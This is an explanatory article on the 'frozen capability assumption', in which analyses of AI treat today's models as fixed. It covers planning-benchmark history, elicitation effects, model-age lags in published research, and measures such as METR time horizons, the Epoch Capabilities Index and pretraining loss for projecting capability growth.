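# The frozen capability assumption: when analyses of AI treat today's models as fixed

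## What the frozen capability assumption is

The frozen capability assumption is the premise, stated or unstated, that AI systems will stay as capable as the ones already tested. For example, a common conclusion among AI researchers in 2023 and 2024 was that large language models cannot plan. These models are programs, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that produce text after training on a very large amount of it. The conclusion came from tests of the models that companies offered at the time, so a reader who used it to judge what AI would do in 2026 also had to assume that AI systems would stay as capable as those models. "Frozen capability assumption" is a descriptive label, not an established term. "Capability" means what a model can do when someone gives it suitable instructions, tools and computing time.

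In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave five OpenAI models problems like those in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. In the simplest set, Blocksworld, the model has to list the moves that rearrange three to five colored blocks into a given stack. GPT-4 did best, averaging about 12% working plans across all the sets. A year later, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) wrote that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning". Unlike the 12% figure, that statement isn't tied to a specific model or date.

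Besides citing test scores, they argued that a model that spends the same time on every token (a word or a piece of one) cannot be reasoning in a principled way, since hard questions ought to take longer than easy ones. In a footnote, they set aside step-by-step prompts and training on step-by-step data, saying that these change the nature of the prompt or the training.

Developers then changed how they trained models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that it solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. They kept the old conclusion in their title and put o1 in a new category, the "large reasoning model", much as OpenAI had done. They also found that o1-preview solved only about 24% of 110 larger problems.

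That gap did not last either. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new and much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a validation program. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234 with far less computing power, and conventional programs are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. The 2024 claim may still hold for models without reasoning training, but it was wrong as a guide to what AI would be able to do two years later.

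### Level, rate and kind

Suppose an economist finds that current models can do a fifth of the tasks in some occupation, and then uses that same fifth to calculate the occupation's employment in 2035. The economist is treating capability as a constant. This is a frozen level, the simplest form of the assumption.

An analyst who extends a trend line assumes that capabilities will keep rising, but at a fixed pace. If the length of task that models can finish has been doubling every six months, two more years at that pace would multiply it by sixteen. The factor would be four if the doubling time stretched to a year, and sixty-four if it shrank to four months. Assuming a frozen rate can therefore produce an overestimate or an underestimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats all three courses as plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or level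 off for lack of data or energy, continue at its current pace, or speed up sharply if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

An analysis can also make the frozen capability assumption by expecting AI to improve at what it already does but not to gain new skills. The essay *Don't treat AI's skillset as static* describes people who expect AI to get better at coding and at assisting research, but never to plan strategy well or to work in the physical world. In response, the essay points out that models could not do arithmetic reliably in 2021, and that most of what impresses people today lies in areas where AI was close to useless five years ago. This record is good evidence that AI gains new skills but, as the essay grants, poor evidence about which ones or in what order. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, finds the same assumption in economic writing of the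 2010s.

The frozen capability assumption is easy to miss when other numbers in an analysis change over time. Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a trading firm that may hold shares in AI companies, model an American economy in which AI spreads year by year toward a ceiling on the share of each sector's work it can take over. They put the ceiling at about 12% in construction and 75% in customer service. They write that it "does not rise as AI models improve" because some work is physical, regulated or dependent on relationships. This reasoning is sound where the law requires a human signature, since a better model does not change the law. But for physical work, it amounts to a forecast about robots, which needs evidence.

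### Declared and silent

Studying existing models is reasonable, but problems can arise when authors generalize from how those models behaved. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes a checklist that helps authors identify when they are doing this. Authors who claim only that a model behaved in a certain way at a specific time are not generalizing. They are generalizing if they suggest that the behavior would recur, or if they attribute a capacity or trait to the model, even if they never mention the future.

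A study of programmers by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, avoids this assumption. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks, and decided at random whether AI tools were allowed on each one. The developers took 19% longer with the tools. The researchers specified early-2025 AI in the title and warned that the result does not imply that future models will fail to speed up developers "in this exact setting". The study is still a good measurement of early-2025 tools, but within a year the results had changed. METR (2026) estimated that members of the original group who took part in a later study finished 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR concluded that late-2025 tools probably did speed developers up, but it could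 not determine by how much, because some of the developers and tasks that stood to gain most had dropped out of the experiment.

Some writers assume fixed capability on purpose, to estimate the minimum change AI will bring. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote in a post quoted by the think tank AEI that even if development stopped at the level of o3 and Gemini 2.5, two models from 2025, a decade of major change in medicine, law and other fields would still follow. He states the assumption openly and doesn't predict that development will stop. If development continues, the changes should be larger.

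When the assumption is unstated, it usually arises because someone drops a qualifier. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, describe a made-up but typical case. Researchers test GPT-4o mini on clinical diagnosis, with its reasoning option off and without tools or web search. Their abstract reads "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", a newspaper prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a clinician or regulator believes it, though nobody has lied. From an audit of 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, they estimate that 52.5% of abstracts frame their conclusions as being about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. They did not rerun the experiments, so the figure measures how often the wording overreaches, not how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

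### Why careful people make it

Few people who treat AI capabilities as fixed in an analysis believe that progress is about to stop. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public, and the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030. The assumption tends to come from research methods. A researcher can test a model that exists, and a reviewer can check the result. Neither can test a model from 2030, and an author who guesses what one will do may be accused of speculating. Publication time also contributes, because a paper can take a year to appear while AI companies release models every few weeks or months.

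Distrust of trend lines is often reasonable too. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* compares naive extrapolation to watching a car accelerate and concluding that it will eventually pass the speed of light. Extending a trend requires knowing what drives it. The researchers who wrote that language models cannot plan were correcting an overestimate. Earlier papers had credited models with planning because their plans looked plausible, though nobody had tried to execute them, and GPT-4 did fail most of the tests.

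These are good reasons for caution about any particular forecast, including the forecast that capabilities will stay constant. An analysis of 2030 that uses the capabilities of 2026 forecasts zero growth, and the analyst has to defend that number like any other. Policymakers face a version of this difficulty that Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

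### Training, compute, elicitation and benchmarks

Judging whether capability will stay fixed requires knowing where it comes from. A language model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a piece of text, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity is the same measure on another scale.

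Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue a text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) connects the view that these systems are "just autocomplete" to this stage, because people mistake the training objective for a description of the finished product. Post-training turns the base model into that product. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training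 makes the successful behavior more likely.

Inference compute is the computing a trained model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers uses far more inference compute than one that answers immediately.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A score depends on both the model and elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and surrounding software (often called a harness or scaffold) that testers use to get the model's best performance. Users of benchmarks often quote the score as though it depended on the model alone. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound, because the system can do at least that much and might do more with a better setup. It might also do worse on tasks outside the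 benchmark, as o1-preview did with larger stacks of blocks.

Planning tests offer a small example of capability rising without a larger training run. OpenAI did not disclose how it built o1, but Valmeekam and colleagues' best guess was a modified GPT-4o with additional reinforcement learning and more computing when answering. If they were right, post-training and inference compute account for the jump from 35.5% to 97.8%. The price per hundred problems also rose, from 65 cents to about $42. Elicitation also raised scores on the same family of tests. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on four sets of planning problems by itself and 91.6% inside software the researchers built around it.

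The o1 comparison rests on a guess about how the model was made. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, leave less room for doubt because testers ran the same model in different ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports scores of 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Those runs used the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A harness that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves raised the maximum-effort score to 98.6%, at a lower total cost. About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for the older GPT-5.6 Sol after the company turned on retained reasoning and the compression of long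 histories. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing the model's parameters, using software that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They reran the games with low scores and kept the better result, which inflates the 95% somewhat.

Gains of this sort predate reasoning models. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted them into five types: tools, prompts, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for further training. They compared enhancements by "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. Toolformer,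 a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took roughly 0.1% as much compute as its original training. Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically took less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, though some enhancements raised the compute needed for each answer, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more. The gains were often confined to one kind of task, and Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results, so they place little confidence in any single figure.

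## Finding the assumption in an analysis

Few authors write that they expect AI to stop improving, so a reader usually has to work out whether an analysis depends on that. Five steps are enough for most papers and forecasts:

1. List the systems the authors tested, with each one's release date and the dates of the tests.
2. Record each system's tier (flagship or cheaper version), its reasoning setting and its tools.
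3. Find the number or premise that carries AI capability into the conclusion.
4. Compare the date of the evidence with the period that the conclusion covers.
5. Check whether the conclusion names a model or refers to "AI" in general.

The first two steps tend to take the most time, because many papers leave the information out.

### Which system, and when

The developer is the safest source for a model's release date. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* dates DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to December 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released it in January 2025. It also dates GPT-4o to May 2023, a year before OpenAI released it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on the Taiwan Neurology Board Examinations (2018–2024)* gives the correct month for GPT-4o, May 2024, but dates R1 to April 2024. Both papers date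 o1 to 2023, about a year before OpenAI released o1-preview.

A product name does not identify the model tested. OpenAI has offered many models under the name ChatGPT, so "we asked ChatGPT" can refer to anything from GPT-3.5 to a model several generations newer. If neither the methods section nor the supplement names the model, the test dates at least narrow down the candidates.

Test dates matter even when a paper gives the model version. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested how well models apply rules with chains of exceptions. Several of its results for leading models did not recur six weeks later with the same prompt and test software, although nobody had announced a new version. Chance may explain part of the change, since one finding that the paper withdrew had rested on only 11 scenarios. *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy* documents its testing well. It reports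 that GPT-4o was released on 13 May 2024 and tested between 29 July and 30 August 2024, and it names GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as later models on which the study should be repeated.

### Tier, reasoning and tools

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the gap between the system tested in a paper and the best one available into three parts. Temporal lag arises when developers release better models after the one in the study. Tier lag arises when researchers test a weaker model although a stronger one from the same family was already available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Gringras and Salahshoor count only pairs released within 90 days of each other. The third part is unreported configuration, meaning that the paper does not give settings such as the reasoning mode, the tools or the prompts. The three parts have different remedies. Correcting temporal lag requires a new test, correcting tier lag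 often requires a bigger budget, and reporting the configuration would take a few more sentences in the methods section.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) is an openly disclosed case of tier lag. Its author ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, and describes four patterns of failure based on eight proofs. An earlier test of AI on unpublished research problems had used GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The author explains in the introduction that Flash was available and those two were not. Someone who saw only the title would expect findings about large language models in general.

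A clinic that plans to buy a cheaper model needs to know how well that model works, so it is reasonable to test it. The mistake is to extend the conclusion to stronger models.

Settings can differ between studies as much as models do. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five chatbots in March 2026 through their public websites, with the extra reasoning features and web search off. *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education* tested five models from mid-2026 with reasoning on, most of them at or near the highest setting. Both papers report these settings, so a reader can tell that comparing the two studies also means comparing settings.

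Few papers report these settings. Gringras and Salahshoor obtained the full text of 4,766 papers that tested language models. Of the 524 whose main model could reason, 21% reported whether reasoning was on. Of the papers on models that could use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 reported every setting that applied.

The three parts can also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor use published scores on a software benchmark to estimate that nine successive downgrades to the model and its settings would lower a leading 2026 system's score from 80.8% to about 10%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those also changes the model, so the estimate illustrates how large the total drop could be.

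### The number that carries capability

When a paper tests a model, its conclusion usually depends on the model's capability through the test score. If a forecast or policy analysis contains no test, the auditor has to look for the assumption in inputs that would change if the AI system were better. These may include the share of tasks that AI can do, the error rate, the cost of a task, or the amount of checking a person has to do afterwards. The auditor then traces each input to its source, which is often an older study with its own models and test dates. An analysis published in 2026 can rest on a score from 2023 that reached it through two or three citations.

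The auditor should then check whether the input changes over the years the analysis covers. In Verschuere and Cameron's model, for example, the assumption is in the fixed ceiling, not in the yearly spread of AI.

Sometimes the assumption is in an argument about how models work, such as Kambhampati and colleagues' point that a model spends equal time on every token. An auditor who looked only for numbers would miss it.

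### Dates and wording

An analysis has at least four dates: the system's release, the tests, the paper's publication, and the end of the period the conclusion covers. *One Run Is Not Enough* appeared in November 2026, but the researchers ran its tests between March and June 2025, on GPT-4o and three small OpenAI models. They found that the models' results on data science tasks varied from run to run. They note that newer models have since replaced these four, and they do not claim that the newer ones are equally unstable.

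They do claim, more generally, that a single run is an unreliable basis for evaluating any model. This is reasonable even though the evidence is old, because the only way to learn whether a new model is stable is to run it more than once. A general claim about method can therefore remain true after the tested models are replaced. Claims about what AI can do go out of date sooner, so the auditor should count the months between the test and the end of the period the claim covers.

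The places to look for the last step are the title, the final sentences of the abstract and any recommendations. Common signs of the assumption are a switch from a model's name to "AI" or "LLMs" and a switch from a past result ("failed in 40% of cases") to a standing limit ("cannot").

### An invented abstract

Suppose that a journal published this abstract in October 2026. The study is invented.

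> Artificial intelligence could be used to decide housing benefit applications. We gave ChatGPT 200 past applications and compared its decisions with those of experienced caseworkers. ChatGPT was correct in 71% of cases and the caseworkers in 94%. Most of ChatGPT's errors came from adding up several sources of income. AI cannot decide benefit applications reliably, so every decision will need full human review. We project that AI will save no more than 8% of caseworkers' time by 2032.

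The methods section adds that the researchers used GPT-4o mini in March 2025, with one prompt and no calculator.

The first sentence gives the subject as "artificial intelligence", which the auditor should keep in mind when the tested system appears. The second sentence names a product, and the methods section identifies the model as GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024. The model was eight months old when the researchers tested it and 27 months old when the paper came out. The study has tier lag, because the stronger GPT-4o was available, and temporal lag, because o1-preview had been out since September 2024. By the publication date, OpenAI had also released GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

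The third sentence gives the score and a clue about how the model was set up. A calculator prevents errors in adding up income, so giving the model one might have removed many of them. The researchers reported that the model had no calculator, but only in the methods section, which few readers of the abstract will see.

In the fourth sentence, "ChatGPT" becomes "AI", and "was correct in 71% of cases" becomes "cannot". The sentence's claim that every decision "will need" full review has no end date.

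The last sentence depends on that review. If a caseworker has to check every decision in full, AI can save little time, and the authors assume this requirement will stay the same until 2032. By requiring full review, the analysis therefore assumes that AI capability is fixed, based on a test of a small model about seven years before the forecast ends.

The evidence supports only the narrower claim that in March 2025, GPT-4o mini without a calculator was less accurate than experienced caseworkers on these 200 applications. The 8% figure could still turn out to be right, for example if the law requires an official to review every decision, but then the authors should cite the law instead of the 71%.

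### How common the mismatch is

Gringras and Salahshoor have the broadest evidence on this. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 records. A language model read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The researchers checked a sample of its work against their own labels.

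They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining a model's scores on many benchmarks. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A paper's gap is the score of the best model available to the public on the test date, minus the score of the best model in the paper. Across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by 4.07 points per year of publication, while the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year. Roughly one paper in six tested the best model available.

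The direction of this result is secure, but its size depends on when the tests took place, which only 18.4% of the full texts state. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that state a date and have a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

The difference matters because the best available model improves every few months. If researchers ran their tests a year before publication, they had weaker models to choose from, and their choice was less dated than it seems. Assuming a delay of 365 days lowers the overall median to 3.83, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. But the 3.52 can't replace the 10.45, because papers that state their dates may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, 28% of medical papers state their dates, compared with 5% of papers on coding.

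Which figure to use depends on the question. The 3.52 figure matters a lot for judging whether researchers choose outdated models. A doctor who reads a paper on the day it appears needs the gap on that day, and the no-delay figure of 14.84 is the closest to it.

Mentions of "ChatGPT" without a version add more uncertainty. Gringras and Salahshoor treated them as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. They could check this default against 189 papers whose full text named a specific OpenAI model, and found that it had overstated the gap in 119 and made no difference in 70. Excluding every paper with such a mention lowers the median to 7.49. Assuming that researchers always used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time lowers it to 2.21, but that assumption is probably too generous.

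On the fifth step, the odds that an abstract draws its conclusion about AI in general rose by about 23% with each year of publication. The overall share of abstracts that do so is 52.5%, but it would be 50.2% using one human coder's judgments alone as the standard and 58.6% using the other's. This share includes both strong and weak cases, because a conclusion drawn from many leading models gets the same label as one drawn from a single cheap model. A smaller share, 8.9% of papers in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, fell short in every way. These papers were at least 12 ECI points behind, had weak or unreported settings, and made a general claim about AI without comparing it with people.

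### Model age in medical research

Calendar time is a cruder measure than capability, but it needs fewer assumptions. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) analyzed 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, the main index of medical research. For about half the records, they could date the newest model named in the title or abstract. The average time from that model's release to the study's publication rose from about four months to about eighteen.

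Some increase would have happened anyway, since a model family with no new releases becomes three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of families, the average would have risen to almost 33 months. Their switch to newer models offset 56% of that rise.

Randomized trials, which carry the most weight in medical decisions, tested especially old models. The models' median age at publication was 21 months, compared with three months for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the choice of model, not to the slowness of trials. Of the trials, 62% had tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials were no further behind than other studies.

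This explanation is plausible, but slow research may still account for part of the lag. The second comparison includes only 22 trials, and the researchers write that it could detect only a large difference. Their method also makes slow trials harder to detect. They treat a study that names GPT-4 as having used the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, even if the trial began a year earlier with an older one. They count a model family as discontinued if its last release came before 2024, even if it was current when the trial started. They would therefore count a team that began with GPT-3.5 in early 2023 and published in 2025 as having chosen a discontinued model.

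*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) approaches the question using the dates on which journals received manuscripts. It covers 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated language models, counting a preprint and its journal version separately. The newest model in each publication was a median of 474 days old when the publication came out. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% still came out after that successor.

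For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili could separate the time before submission from the time after it. The model was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Faster peer review would shorten only the smaller part of the delay. The earlier part could include late adoption of new models, the research itself, writing, and rejections by other journals, but the dates don't show how much each contributed.

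The rise in model age since 2023 is less certain than the overall level, because most of the 2023 publications came from existing reviews and nearly all of the 2026 ones came from new searches. Also, few chatbots in 2023 had existed long enough to be old. A separate analysis of 5,343 medical papers by Kim and colleagues supports the overall level. It found a median model age of 14.2 months, the same as in the health-related publications Gabashvili studied.

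### Old models and wrong conclusions

None of these three studies repeated the papers' experiments, so none shows that the papers' conclusions were wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor stress this limit. If old models were producing many false negatives, papers with negative conclusions might be expected to have used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor tested this and found no reliable difference. That is weak evidence, since the papers asked different questions, but it doesn't support the idea that outdated models explain most of the pessimistic findings.

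The only way to find out whether a particular paper's conclusion holds for newer models is to run its tests again. Newer models overturned the original conclusion about planning, but Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, found that their own earlier conclusion still held. They had concluded that language models are not ready to replace people at deciding, from a paper's title and abstract, whether it belongs in a literature review. When they repeated the benchmark, they compared seven older models, including GPT-4o, with eight newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a sample of 1,726 papers. The average score rose only from 0.347 to 0.365, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

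One likely reason is that capability was not the main obstacle. Scores differed more between reviews than between models, and Huotala and colleagues point out that some selection criteria are impossible to judge from a title and abstract. A better model cannot supply the missing information. The new models may also be more capable than this test showed. The team ran six of the eight at low reasoning effort, having found earlier that more effort added little, and has not yet tried software that lets the models work as agents.

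## Estimating how fast capability is growing

Running an old test on new models shows how much a result has changed. An analysis of later years also needs an estimate of how fast capability is growing, and scores on a single benchmark are a poor basis for one. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzle games and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

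The median delay between submission and publication in Gabashvili's sample was 137 days. With that delay, a paper submitted at the launch would have come out in July or August, still reporting scores under 1%, shortly before GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. Analysts could not have inferred this jump from the March score alone, because a model that fails nearly every task may be close to succeeding or very far from it. Nor can a benchmark measure further progress once a model scores 100%. Analysts who want a trend therefore use measures that can outlast a single benchmark.

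### Time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and the researchers fit a curve to its results:

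P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

T is the time a person needs to complete a task, H is the model's horizon, and b sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the chance of success, averaged across tasks, is one half. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

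In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months. They found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for newer models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an expanded set as nearly saturated by February, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that for a replacement set of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours each, having two specialists do every task would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

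The result also depends on a small number of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's measured time horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which developers train their models on.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have required less improvement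 in AI capability than it appears to have.

The measure's largest weakness is that its tasks are tidier than most work. METR makes them self-contained so that a program can score them, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, the November update included some work that requires judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

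Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with records of what AI agents complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived those estimates from ECI scores, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. The companies' records may also include tasks that nobody could have finished.

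Still, the gap is large at lower reliability too. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon on such tasks would complete well over half of them. The 27-hour figure is good evidence about well-specified software problems, but an analyst who applies it to ordinary work will overestimate what AI can do there.

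### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI depends less on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI's software looks for the values that best fit all the known scores together. It can place two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

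The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than a score of 130. Neighboring models are also hard to rank. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 points (uncertainty range 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0), but the ranges mostly overlap. The index works better for comparing the pace of progress across years. But it reflects only the skills that benchmarks test, and developers choose what to train partly based on the same benchmarks.

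### The cost of a fixed score

Another approach is to track the lowest price at which any model reaches a fixed benchmark score. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that this price has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10 today would cost about 77 cents in a year and 6 cents in two.

The rate at which prices fall varies widely between tests. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, whereas a rate of 13-fold a year would have produced about a 47-fold drop over 18 months. An analyst who needs to estimate the future price of a particular task should look for the price trend on similar tasks.

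Falling costs matter most when an analysis rules AI out as too expensive. They don't indicate when a model will beat the highest score so far. The best available model can also become more expensive in the meantime, as happened with o1-preview on the planning problems.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave each correct next token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

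In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

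The exact multiple is uncertain because the steep part of the trend covers less than a year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI's sample is small and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss without any change in ability.

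A more basic problem is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to proposals to use loss as a limit on AI development. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are ECI points, the difference equals almost two years of progress at the frontier's average pace of about 12.5 points a year. OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone who followed only loss would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped while models were learning to reason through hard problems.

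Since February the mismatch has reversed. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers found no break in the ECI to match the one in OpenAI's loss. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat. This explanation is tentative, and until someone confirms it, a sevenfold change in the loss trend does not justify multiplying a capability forecast by seven.

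### From a doubling time to a range

Time horizon is the easiest of these measures to project, because the formula needs only a starting value and a doubling time:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

H0 is the horizon today, t is the number of months ahead, and d is the doubling time in months. If H0 is 27 hours and d is 3.6 months, the horizon doubles 3.33 times in a year, which multiplies it by about 10, to about 270 hours. The table shows how much the projected horizon depends on d.

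| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 270 hours | about 2,740 hours |
| 7 months | about 89 hours | about 290 hours |
| 12 months | 54 hours | 108 hours |
| No further growth | 27 hours | 27 hours |

The 3.6-month row is METR's recent estimate, and the seven-month row is roughly what METR found in 2025 for the preceding six years. The two rows differ by a factor of three after one year and by a factor of more than nine after two. In working time, the two-year result is well over a year of one person's labor in the 3.6-month row and about seven weeks in the seven-month row.

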